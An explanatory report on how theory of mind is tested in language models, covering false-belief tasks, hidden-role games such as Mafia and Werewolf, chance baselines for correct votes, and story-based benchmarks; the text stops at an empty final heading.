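# Testing theory of mind in language models: behaviour, private questions and activation probes

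## What is theory of mind, and how do hidden-role games test for it?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. For example, a driver uses it when she brakes because she guesses that a pedestrian staring at a phone has not noticed the car. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes and children since the late 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have begun to test for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In most of their tests, the model either reads a short story and answers a question about what a character thinks, or plays a game of bluff in which some players have a secret role and lie about it.

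In both forms, a tester has to infer the thinking behind an answer or a move, and more than one kind of thinking can lead to the same one. Testers faced this difficulty before language models existed.

### The false-belief test

The primatologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in the paper "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" They said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. To test for it, they showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. They froze each tape near the end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials.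 All three errors were on one problem, in which the actor had to lift cement blocks out of a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff interpreted her choices to mean that she thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them.

They recognised that Sarah might instead have remembered a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. Or she might have imagined herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done, which credits the actor with a purpose but requires no view of what the actor knows. Three philosophers who commented on the paper, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, each raised a more general version of this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), the objection is that whenever two animals are in the same mental state, one can predict what the other will do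 by consulting its own state. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, give a very simple example. A knows that there is chocolate in the basket, sees B searching for food, and correctly expects B to look in the basket. To make this prediction, A only needs to know where the chocolate is.

The philosophers' remedy was to make the other party's belief false. The other party will then act on that belief rather than on the facts, so a subject who knows only the facts will predict the wrong action. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983. In a version from *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017), a boy called Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. While he is away, his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Children are asked where Murat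 will look when he comes back for it. The right answer is the drawer. Most three-year-olds say the toy box, where the chocolate is, but most children get it right by about five.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one. Bloom and German point out that the child must also follow two characters, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Murat *will* look, not where he should. A child can fail at any of these and still understand that people hold false beliefs.

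Beliefs can also be about beliefs. A *first-order belief* is a belief about the world: the chocolate is in the toy box, or Ann is Mafia. A *second-order belief* is a belief about someone's belief: Murat thinks the chocolate is in the drawer, or Ben thinks I am Mafia. A child who passes the test has therefore formed a second-order belief. (Psychologists usually number these things one lower. They call the same feat "first-order theory of mind", because it involves one mind other than the child's own.)

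Arslan and colleagues lengthen the story to test whether children can work out what one person thinks another believes. Murat, passing the window, sees Ayla move the chocolate, but she does not notice him. Later, with both children out of the room, their mother moves it again, to the TV stand. The question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look. A child who reports where the chocolate really is will say the TV stand, and one who works out where Murat believes it is will say the toy box. The correct answer, the drawer, requires working out what Ayla thinks Murat believes. When the researchers put such stories to 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% of the answers were correct, and 65% of the wrong ones followed what Murat actually believes rather than what Ayla thinks he believes.

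The researchers could tell this because they designed the story so that each way of reasoning leads to a different piece of furniture. In hidden-role games, different ways of reasoning rarely lead to such clearly different actions.

### The rules of the games

In a hidden-role game, a minority with secret roles deceives a majority that must work out who they are. Most of these games are modelled on Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 while studying psychology at Moscow State University. Werewolf is the same game with wolves instead of gangsters.

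Each player secretly receives a role. The Mafia members learn who their partners are, while the villagers learn only their own role and how many Mafia there are. Play alternates between night and day. At night the Mafia secretly choose a villager to kill. In the morning everyone learns who died, and the survivors discuss and vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game and, in many versions, reveals their role. The villagers win once they have voted out every Mafia member. The Mafia win when they are as numerous as the villagers, because the villagers can no longer outvote them. Many versions give some villagers special powers. A detective, or Sheriff, learns one player's allegiance each night, and a Doctor can protect one player from being killed.

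Avalon replaces the killings with five quests. Players propose and vote on a team for each quest, and a hidden Evil player on the team can secretly make the quest fail. In Among Us, crew members do chores around a spaceship while hidden impostors kill them, and the survivors meet to vote out suspects.

A small game of Mafia will serve as an example throughout. The seven players are Ann, Ben, Carl, Dina, Emil, Fay and Gus. Ann and Dina are the Mafia, and nobody has special powers. On the first night the Mafia kill Gus, which leaves four villagers against two Mafia. If the villagers vote out one of their own the next day, the Mafia kill another that night and win, because only two villagers are left against the two of them.

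The two sides face different problems. Ben, a villager, needs a first-order belief about who the Mafia are. A role is a fact, but he cannot look it up, so he has to infer it from what people seem to want. A villager who honestly suspects Carl and a Mafia member who needs Carl gone may say nearly the same words for different reasons. Ann, who is Mafia, already knows which side everyone is on. She has to track second-order beliefs, such as who suspects her and what Emil will believe if she accuses Carl.

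Ben may have no evidence to go on. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analysed a formal version of the game that opens with a vote and runs until one side is gone. They proved that without detectives, the villagers' best strategy is to eliminate someone at random for as long as villagers hold the majority. The Mafia can behave exactly as villagers would until they have the numbers to win, so if they lie perfectly, their behaviour gives nothing away. A game of Mafia therefore tests a villager's theory of mind only to the extent that the liars slip up, which depends on who the other players are.

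### From evidence to result

In a hidden-role game, each player uses what they have seen and heard to form a belief about the others, and then makes a public statement or votes. Together, the votes lead to an elimination and eventually to a win or a loss. The game record includes the evidence each player received and the statements, votes and results, but not the players' beliefs.

On the first day of the example game, Ann opens by accusing Carl without giving a reason. Dina agrees at once. Carl protests, and Fay accuses Ann. In the vote, Ann, Dina and Emil name Carl, Carl and Fay name Ann, and Ben votes last.

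Suppose Ben votes for Carl, who goes out by four votes to two. Ben has made a mistake, and there are at least two possible reasons. He may have found Ann convincing and believed that Carl was Mafia. Or he may have noticed Dina backing an unsupported accusation and concluded that she and Ann were partners, but then seen three votes against Carl and gone along for fear of becoming the next suspect. In that case his decision lost the game even though his belief was correct. Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026), whose *MafiaScope* system questions players privately during play, observe that the two cases need different fixes. Ben needs to get better at reading people in the first case and at acting on what he has read in the second.

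Now suppose he votes for Ann. The record of the vote is the same whether he made the inference about Dina and trusted it or had no idea and picked a name at random. Two of the five other players are Mafia, so a random pick lands on one of them two times in five.

A correct belief can also come from the rules alone. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, pose a small puzzle based on Avalon. Two of the five players are Evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and then Carol and Dave go on another that also fails. Each pair must contain an Evil player, which accounts for both of them, so Eve is Good. Two of the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did not reach this answer. As with the chocolate in the basket, a solver can get the right answer from the facts, without considering what Eve wants or thinks.

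Public statements are no better a guide to belief than votes, at least on the Mafia's side. Ann's role led her to say that Carl was Mafia, although she knew he was not. The result is even weaker evidence of what any one player thinks. If Ben votes for Ann, the count is three against three, and under the rules Braverman and colleagues use, chance decides who goes. Carl could be out even if Ben's reasoning was faultless. A win for the Mafia is just as ambiguous, since Ann may have fooled the villagers or they may have blundered without her help. Mirakhor (2026) asks whether language-model players genuinely deceive or win by other means, in a thesis that draws on more than 8,700 games of Among Us across 21 families of models.

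A *behavioural test* scores only what the model visibly does, including its answers to questions about a story and its statements, votes and wins in a game. An *outcome measure* is a behavioural score based only on the result, such as a win rate or the share of correct votes. Ben's vote is then scored only as right or wrong, so the two Bens who voted for Carl get the same mark.

### Two meanings of "probe"

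Researchers who want to know what a model believes can ask it or try to read the belief from its internal workings. The literature uses "probe" for both methods.

Karpov and colleagues use "probing" to mean asking a player a question privately. They copy the conversation as that player has seen it, add a question such as which of the others looks most suspicious, and record the answer. The question and answer are not added to the history that the player continues from, and the other players never see them. This would be impossible with a person, who would remember being asked. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2026) use "probing" in the same sense. They query the beliefs of a group of simulated medical specialists at set points without altering the dialogue.

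In work on the internals of language models, a probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, found that a linear classifier, which does little more than take a weighted sum, could recover from a model's activations what different characters in a story believed. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "probing" more loosely, in a heading for ordinary behavioural experiments.

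In this report, a *private question* is a question put to a copy of the model's conversation, whose answer no player sees. A *belief report* is the model's answer to a private question about roles or other players' views. An *activation probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a belief or a lie from the model's activations. The model that plays Ann can lie in a belief report. An activation probe does not depend on what the model chooses to say, but it first has to be trained on examples whose correct labels are already known.

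## How often is a correct vote only a guess?

A correct vote is evidence of social reasoning only if a player who did no social reasoning would probably have voted differently. The simplest player of this kind picks a name at random, and the rules of the game are enough to calculate how often that player would be right.

### Guessing a name

On the first day of the example game, two of Ben's five fellow players are Mafia, so a random pick is right 40% of the time. This is the *base rate*, the share of hidden-role players among those being judged.

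Over 20 votes of this kind, a pure guesser gets 8 right on average, but some guessers will be lucky. The chance of getting exactly k right is

C(20, k) × 0.4^k × 0.6^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 votes are the right ones. Adding this up for every k from 12 to 20 gives 5.7%. A score of 60% looks well above chance, yet about one guesser in eighteen reaches it. A tester who tried twenty models, all of them guessing, should expect one to do so.

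The base rate also changes as players leave. If the village votes out Dina, and Ann then kills Fay, Ben has three players to choose from and only one is Mafia, so a guess is right a third of the time. In other games the rate rises. *SocialGrid* (2026), a benchmark with the same two sides as Among Us, starts with five crewmates and two impostors. A crewmate's guess is right 33% of the time at first, 40% after one crewmate has gone and 50% after two. The benchmark uses 33% throughout, partly because most of its votes come early and partly because failing to beat a low baseline is stronger evidence of poor performance. Models of every size scored close to 33%, so the fixed baseline did no harm there. It would be misleading in a study that reported success, because a model that scored 45% on late votes would beat the 33% baseline while doing worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

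### Guessing through a whole game

Wins need a baseline of their own. Suppose that every elimination by vote is random and nobody has special powers.

- On the first day, two of the six living players are Mafia, so the vote removes one of them with probability 2/6, or 1/3. (The group can lose any of the six, whereas Ben would not vote for himself.)
- If the vote removes a villager instead, the Mafia win that night on equal numbers.
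- If the vote removes a Mafia member, a villager still dies that night, which leaves three villagers and one Mafia. The next vote finds the last one with probability 1/4.
- If that vote misses, two villagers are left, and the night kill again makes the sides equal.

The village therefore has to be right twice running, which happens in 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 of games, or about 8%.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, solved the general case. Let w(n, m) be the Mafia's chance of winning when n players are alive at the start of a day and m of them are Mafia. Then

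w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1).

The first term covers votes that remove a villager, and the second covers votes that remove a Mafia member. Either way, a villager dies that night, so the next day begins with two fewer players. Working back from the final positions gives the Mafia's chance of winning for any starting group. In large games this is roughly m divided by the square root of n. That fits Braverman and colleagues' finding that the two sides have comparable chances when the number of Mafia members is about the square root of the total number of players.

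Adding villagers can improve the Mafia's chance of winning. Under Migdał's rules, a single Mafia member wins 37.5% of four-player games, but 40.6% of games with five more villagers. This can happen because an extra villager who makes the total number of players odd gives the Mafia member one more person to hide among without giving the village another round of voting.

The rule for ending the game matters even more. Migdał lets play continue when the sides are equal, with a random elimination. From four players with two Mafia, the Mafia then win 3/4 of the time instead of always. With six players and two Mafia, their chance is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 3/8 = 5/8, so the village wins 3/8 of games. This rule makes the village's chance four and a half times the 1/12 above, without any improvement in the players' ability to read people.

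Karpov and colleagues ran 240 seven-player games of MafiaScope, each with two Mafia, and the village won 67, or 28%. Random play would have won the village 20 games if its chance of winning each game was 1/12, or 90 if it was 3/8. The correct figure depends on an end-of-game rule that the paper does not give, so the villagers did either more than three times as well as chance or about a quarter worse.

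Neither figure is a fair baseline, because these games also have a Doctor and a Sheriff. If the Doctor protects the Mafia's target on the first night, all seven players reach the first vote. By the same arithmetic, with the Mafia winning on equal numbers, a village voting at random then wins 8/35 of games, or 23%, even if the Doctor never saves anyone again. The Sheriff's first check finds a Mafia member one time in three, and villagers who believe him can vote correctly without judging anyone else's behaviour. A fair baseline would come from simulated games in which the Doctor and Sheriff do their jobs and everyone else votes at random unless the Sheriff names a suspect. Without that baseline, readers can infer little about the villagers' reasoning from the 28% figure.

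A village can also do worse than chance. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) analysed 7,416 games of Mafia between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, in groups of 8 to 100. They scored each elimination by vote against the Mafia's share of the players then alive, to account for the changing base rate. In some games the players could vote but not talk. These silent villages did no better than chance in any of nine combinations of group size and Mafia size, and did worse in six. Huang and Xiao suggest that the Mafia were steering the result through their own votes and their choice of victims. A village that matches chance may therefore be resisting some of that influence.

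### A game with a fifty-fifty baseline

Most of these complications disappear in Mini-Mafia, a game that Costa and Vicente (2025) designed in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* so that one vote decides the outcome. The four players are a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote without seeing one another's votes. If the detective and the mafioso vote for each other, the villager casts the deciding vote, and would be right half the time by tossing a coin.

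Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games with ten models. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger and more expensive model, voted correctly 50.6% of the time, indistinguishable from a coin toss. In one game, Sonnet told the others it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted against her.

They also found that a short formula predicts the results:

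logit(p) = v × (m − d).

Here p is the mafioso's chance of winning, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when p is one half. The letter m stands for the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d for the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v for what Costa and Vicente call the villager's detection. When v is zero, the villager is only guessing. A higher v increases the effect of the difference between m and d, whichever is larger, so if the mafioso argues better than the detective, a villager with a higher v is *more* likely to vote for the wrong person. It seems safer to read v as responsiveness to the stronger case than as insight into who is lying.

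A villager's score also depends on the other players. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini announced its information in the first round of 99.8% of games. Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of games, which left the villager with much less information.

Larger games can also yield scores that guessing does not explain. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) tested ten models as villagers in Werewolf, where a random vote would be right 43% of the time. GPT-5-mini voted for a werewolf 77% of the time and GPT-4o 76%. The four smallest models were not reliably better than chance, and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, was right only 16% of the time. Nine of the ten models failed to reliably beat chance in at least one of the six hidden-role games.

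A player cannot reach 77% accuracy by guessing, but might reach it without social reasoning. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o became more accurate from the first day to the second, as night-time inspection results and the record of earlier votes built up. A villager can use both just by going along with other players.

### Copying other players

Ben votes last in the example game, after three players have named Carl and two have named Ann. If his habit is to join the larger group, he votes for Carl and is wrong. If Fay's accusation had persuaded one more person than Ann's, the same habit would have led him to vote correctly.

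*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case. In one game of Werewolf, a trained model played the villagers. Their Seer, who can inspect one player each night, gave a speech about whom she suspected. The other three villagers repeated most of it word for word, all four voted for the same werewolf, and the village won. The same model played Chameleon, a game it had not trained on, in which one player does not know a secret word and has to bluff. As the Chameleon, it repeated another player's clue and accusation, and all five players voted out an innocent person. Scoring only the votes would give the villagers full marks, even though copying another player leads to a wrong vote when that player is wrong.

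Models copy votes outside these games as well. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) had several models answer difficult science questions together and vote on the best answer. When they could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. Some models cited an answer's existing majority as a reason for choosing it.

Copying also makes a high score more likely by chance. Suppose the 20 votes in the earlier calculation came from five games, with four villagers voting in each. In each game, one villager guesses and the others copy him, except any villager he names. There are then only five independent guesses, and 12 correct votes require only three of them to be right. The chance of that is about 32%, compared with 5.7% if all 20 votes were independent guesses.

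Secret ballots do not fully solve this, because players can copy what others say before anyone votes. In Huang and Xiao's games everyone voted at the same moment, but in some games the players wrote their statements all at once and in others they spoke in turn. Landslides, in which one player received at least three-quarters of the votes, happened on 13% to 14% of days in both formats. They targeted Mafia at 2.53 times the chance rate when players had written their statements independently, but at only 1.08 times after players had spoken in turn. Later speakers named the first speaker in 49% of their statements, compared with 18% when everyone wrote at once. First speakers were eliminated 1.66 times as often as their share of the players would predict, and most were innocent.

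### Reacting to surface cues

Liars may also give themselves away by how they talk. A player can learn that Mafia members tend to use certain phrases and vote against whoever uses them, without any idea of what anyone believes or wants.

In an early demonstration, Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022, *Putting the Con in Context*) recruited 460 people online to play Mafia by text chat and analysed 44 of the games. They trained three classifiers on the daytime messages, excluding the votes. The simplest used only the player's own messages. The second used each message and the conversation before it to estimate whether a Mafia member had written the message. The third used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compare how likely each message would be from a Mafia member and from a bystander. They then ranked the players in each game from most to least suspicious. The Mafia members' average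 position was 3.4 under random classification, 3.0 with the simplest classifier, and 1.8 and 2.0 with the two that used the whole conversation.

So the text did contain information about roles, but it is hard to say how much because the test set had only five games. The two better classifiers also labelled 74% of players correctly, but calling everybody a bystander would have scored the same, since 29 of the 39 players in the test were bystanders.

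The cues were simple. The researchers labelled six games by hand, five of them from the training set, and counted certain kinds of messages. In the training games, Mafia members referred to other players and talked about eliminating someone about twice as often as bystanders did. They also asked more often for suggestions about whom to eliminate, and never expressed confusion. In the sixth game, the GPT-2 classifier gave its highest suspicion score, 0.98, to a bystander who kept accusing people. Silence was also informative, since only three of the 72 silent players in the 44 games were Mafia.

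A modern language model can do something similar without special training. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of 28 of the human games and 35 games between copies of GPT-4o, and asked it to name the two Mafia members in each. It named at least one correctly in 59% of the human games and 52% of the GPT-4o games, compared with 40% and 38% expected by chance. Its explanations relied on how many votes a player had received and on behaviour it called typical of the Mafia. In one game it accused a bystander, Ronny, because others kept voting for him and he tried to turn suspicion elsewhere, though an innocent player under attack might do the same.

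The random baseline here was too low because it included guesses at players the Mafia had killed at night, whom GPT-4-Turbo could identify from the transcript. By the third day of a ten-player game, the Mafia has usually killed two players this way. Ruling them out raises the chance of randomly naming at least one Mafia member from 38% to 46%. GPT-4-Turbo still did better, at 69% in the model games that lasted that long, but by a smaller margin than the published comparison suggests.

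Some cues depend on a quirk of the model playing. In the opening games of Huang and Xiao's experiment, when all players wrote at once, 91% of villagers' first statements included a claim to be a citizen, but only 30% of the Mafia's did. The first vote found a Mafia member in 13 of 23 games, compared with about four expected by chance. The players kept private strategy notes from one game to the next, and within two or three games most villagers had stopped making the claim. First-day accuracy eventually fell from 3 times chance to 1.2 times chance, so the opening games alone would have given an inflated picture of the players' ability to detect the Mafia.

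Other cues have nothing to do with roles. In Mini-Mafia, detectives won 71.7% of the time when they spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall, and mafiosi gained a similar advantage from speaking last. Names also had a small effect, with players called Bob winning about two percentage points more often than players called Diana.

### The Jester

In ordinary Mafia, it is hard to tell a player who reacts to cues from one who thinks about motives, because both vote for whoever looks most suspicious. Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, calls this the cue-sufficiency problem and tries to distinguish the two kinds of player by adding a role, the Jester. The Jester belongs to neither side and wins only by being voted out, in which case both the villagers and the werewolves lose.

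A player who acts guilty may now be a werewolf who has slipped up, in which case the villagers should vote him out, or a Jester who is doing it on purpose, in which case they should leave him alone. To choose well, a voter has to work out what the player wants people to think. The Jester works like the moved chocolate in the false-belief test, because the shortcut of voting out whoever acts guilty and reasoning about the player's intentions lead to different answers.

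Mittal ran 60 ten-player games, each with six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and a Jester. The same model played every role in a game. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each played ten games with a Jester that kept notes on what had worked before and ten with a Jester that did not. Over all 60 games, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. Mittal summarises the Jester's win rate as 60–70%, which is true of four of the six sets of ten games. In the other two sets, the Jester won 30% and 40%.

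GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, and so lost at once. A random elimination among nine survivors would pick the Jester one time in nine. Unlike the villagers, each werewolf knew who the other was, so any other suspicious-looking player had to be either on the villagers' side or the Jester. The werewolves' instructions also included a warning against voting somebody out merely for looking suspicious.

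As a control, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager and had GPT-4.1 play 11 more games. The villagers won all 11, compared with 35% of matching games with the Jester. GPT-4.1's villagers would have seemed excellent at reading people if they had been tested only in games without the Jester.

The villagers' failures are weaker evidence than the werewolves'. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished transcripts and guess the roles, and it identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from random guessing among the four roles. If nothing in the conversation distinguished a Jester from a werewolf, even a villager who understood the Jester's motives might have been unable to spot one. A werewolf could also have seen the danger and voted with the others anyway. Mittal suggests asking players during the game what they think others believe, which would help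 tell these cases apart.

Each set also has only ten games. If GPT-4.1's werewolves make this mistake in 7 games out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 40% to 89%. That is well above one in nine, so chance does not explain the mistake. But ten games are too few for reliable finer comparisons. In the original games, keeping notes lowered GPT-4.1's success as the Jester from 70% to 60%. When Mittal repeated the test with about 30 games per condition and shuffled the roles among the player names each time, keeping notes raised it from 63% to 93%. The self-defeating votes continued in the repeated test, and rose to 93% of games when the Jester kept notes.

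### What a score of correct votes needs

A correct-vote score needs a chance baseline calculated for each vote from the players still alive. The baseline should also account for information the rules reveal, such as who was killed at night or what a trusted Sheriff found. A simple strategy like "vote for the most accused player", where available, provides a more demanding comparison than a random pick.

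The score also needs to be based on enough votes. Suppose a model votes correctly 60% of the time where chance is 40%. If a tester wants fewer than 5% of guessers to pass, the pass mark for 20 votes has to be 13 correct, which this model will reach only 42% of the time. With 50 votes the pass mark is 27, and the model will reach it 84% of the time. These figures assume that the votes are independent. Votes from the same game share a conversation and often a ringleader, so Huang and Xiao treat the whole game as the unit when they calculate their margins of error.

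Finally, players should vote before they learn how others are voting, as they do in Mini-Mafia, and ideally after writing their arguments independently. In MafiaScope, players announce their votes publicly one after another, so only the first voter of the day decides without knowing anyone else's vote.

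## What do question-and-answer benchmarks miss, and can better behavioural tests catch it?

Tests that ask questions about a character in a short story avoid some problems of hidden-role games, because there are no other players to copy and the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's skill at lying. But a model can get the right answer without thinking about the character's mind, and researchers have argued since 2023 about how often that happens.

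### The bag of popcorn

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the version he published in 2024, in which he gave eleven models two kinds of story. In one, somebody moves an object while another character is away, as Ayla did with the chocolate. In the other, a container has a misleading label. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

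Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) summarise a dilemma that Kosinski saw here in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists may have to give up tests they have relied on for decades. Ullman (2023) rejected both options in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He argued that one can accept the tests and still be sceptical of a machine that passes them, and that a few revealing failures should count for more than a high average.

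Ullman's evidence came from small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one of the originals, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 and several other models gave that answer. Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should believe that the bag contains popcorn, but the models still answered that she believed it contained chocolate.

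A model would make this mistake if it had only learned that characters in such stories believe the label, or if it understood beliefs but did not work out that Sam could see the popcorn. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) tested the second explanation by spelling out inferences that human readers make for themselves, and the models improved significantly. The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these additions removed many of the errors.

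Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on the altered stories than on the originals, although the models did worse still. They also suggest that the wording may mislead. Readers expect a story to mention things for a reason, so a story that dwells on a label makes the label seem important. Somebody who watched Sam pick up a clear plastic bag would get no such hint. Ullman's results therefore show that the models' success was fragile, but not that the models were unable to attribute beliefs.

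### Where models stood by late 2025

Newer models do well on the traditional tasks. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions covering 46 tasks, most of them adapted from psychology. The Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored over 80%. Average accuracy on individual questions clustered between 90% and 100% for the kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks.

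The tasks that were new to such benchmarks were harder, including some that young children can do. GPT-5.1 answered 96% of questions about hidden emotions correctly, but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether a model can tell if a person has seen enough of something to know about it. Children usually learn to do this before they understand hidden emotions. On questions about what other people perceive, the median accuracy was about 20%, although the human annotators agreed on every answer. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the models seem to have favoured particular wrong answers.

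Tong and colleagues take this uneven profile as a sign that the models imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language. Weak spatial reasoning could also produce a similar profile. One of the perspective-taking tasks repeats five examples with different nouns, so a model that misreads one layout will get many questions wrong. The models had to answer with a letter and no written reasoning, which may have lowered scores on questions that take several steps.

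### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model may score well on a traditional task only because it has seen the task before. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) attributes most of the early success to training data in which the classic tests were so common that a model only had to recognise them.

Hu and colleagues call a related problem "training away". They imagine a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Whenever it fails, its maker adds the missing answer, so its score rises but it never learns to multiply. A company that trained its model on published failures, such as the transparent bag, could create the same illusion of progress. Outsiders cannot check whether this has happened to a model they can use only through a company's servers, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models that no longer change.

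New stories do not solve the problem if an old shortcut still works. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass the standard false-belief test without reasoning about beliefs. Sometimes a model does not even need that rule. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just by knowing that forks are usually kept there.

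A model can also answer a question about one belief correctly while misjudging other beliefs in the same story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but also say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see her move it, so he has no reason to think that. A benchmark that scores only the answer about where Bob will look would miss this mistake.

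OmniToM therefore tests whether a model can identify the whole set of beliefs in a story. For each of 895 stories from an earlier benchmark, the model lists the relevant facts, what each character believes, and what the characters believe about one another's beliefs. In a separate stage, it labels each entry in a reference list for seven properties, including whether the entry is true, who has access to the information, and how the character came to believe it. The reference lists contain 22,343 entries, about a third of which are plain facts about the story.

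The F1 score for the model's own list combines the share of its entries that match the reference with the share of the reference that it covers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 61.6 out of 100, and also did best on ordinary questions about the same stories, answering 80.7% correctly. But Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models on the lists, with 58.0, and last on the questions, with 54.0%. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event the character had missed. Models also listed plain facts more reliably than characters' beliefs. When labelling the reference entries, they were right about who had access to the information only 56% to 75% of the time.

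OmniToM gives better evidence that correct answers do not always come with accurate belief lists than it does of how many beliefs a model gets wrong. These numbers do not mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro gets nearly 40% of beliefs wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and on 21 stories that people had annotated by hand, its lists scored only 72.9 against the human lists. GPT-5 judged whether two entries meant the same thing. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced it as judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking barely changed. Omissions also lower scores. In one worked example, the model's list leaves out that two people are colleagues, which the model might well have known if asked.

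### The same words, a different answer

Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that these are faults of particular tests. Wimmer and Perner's false-belief test ruled out one shortcut by making the character's belief differ from the facts, and the Jester role in Werewolf ruled out another. A well-designed test should be able to do the same for a language model.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, apply this idea in the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. (A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without communicating, because it stands out to all of them.) Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and win if they choose the same word. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The intended choice depends on who knows what:

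- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which relates to both.
- If the tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think about sewing, so the tailor has to give up "fabric".
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

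Because the words stay the same, no fixed preference works in all three cases. Two players choosing at random would both pick the intended word one time in sixteen.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two cases. Most of the others succeeded in only 20–30% of games in the second case, usually failing because the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches". In the third case, nearly all the models failed almost every game, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled, when the prompt didn't tell them to think about what the other player knew. With that prompt, most succeeded in 10–30% of games.

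The second case is the most convincing test. The surgeon can get it right by choosing the obvious medical word, but the tailor has to set aside knowledge that the surgeon lacks. The third case is more debatable, because a player who knows nothing about the partner could reasonably choose "stitches", the only word that connects two of the others. Rocca and colleagues did not test what people would choose, but most failures in this case came from players choosing the word for their own profession, which is hard to defend on any view.

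Gemini 3.1 Pro's success also calls for some caution because the model wrote the ten scenarios, so the words suited its own associations, and it played only with a copy of itself.

### Creating a belief

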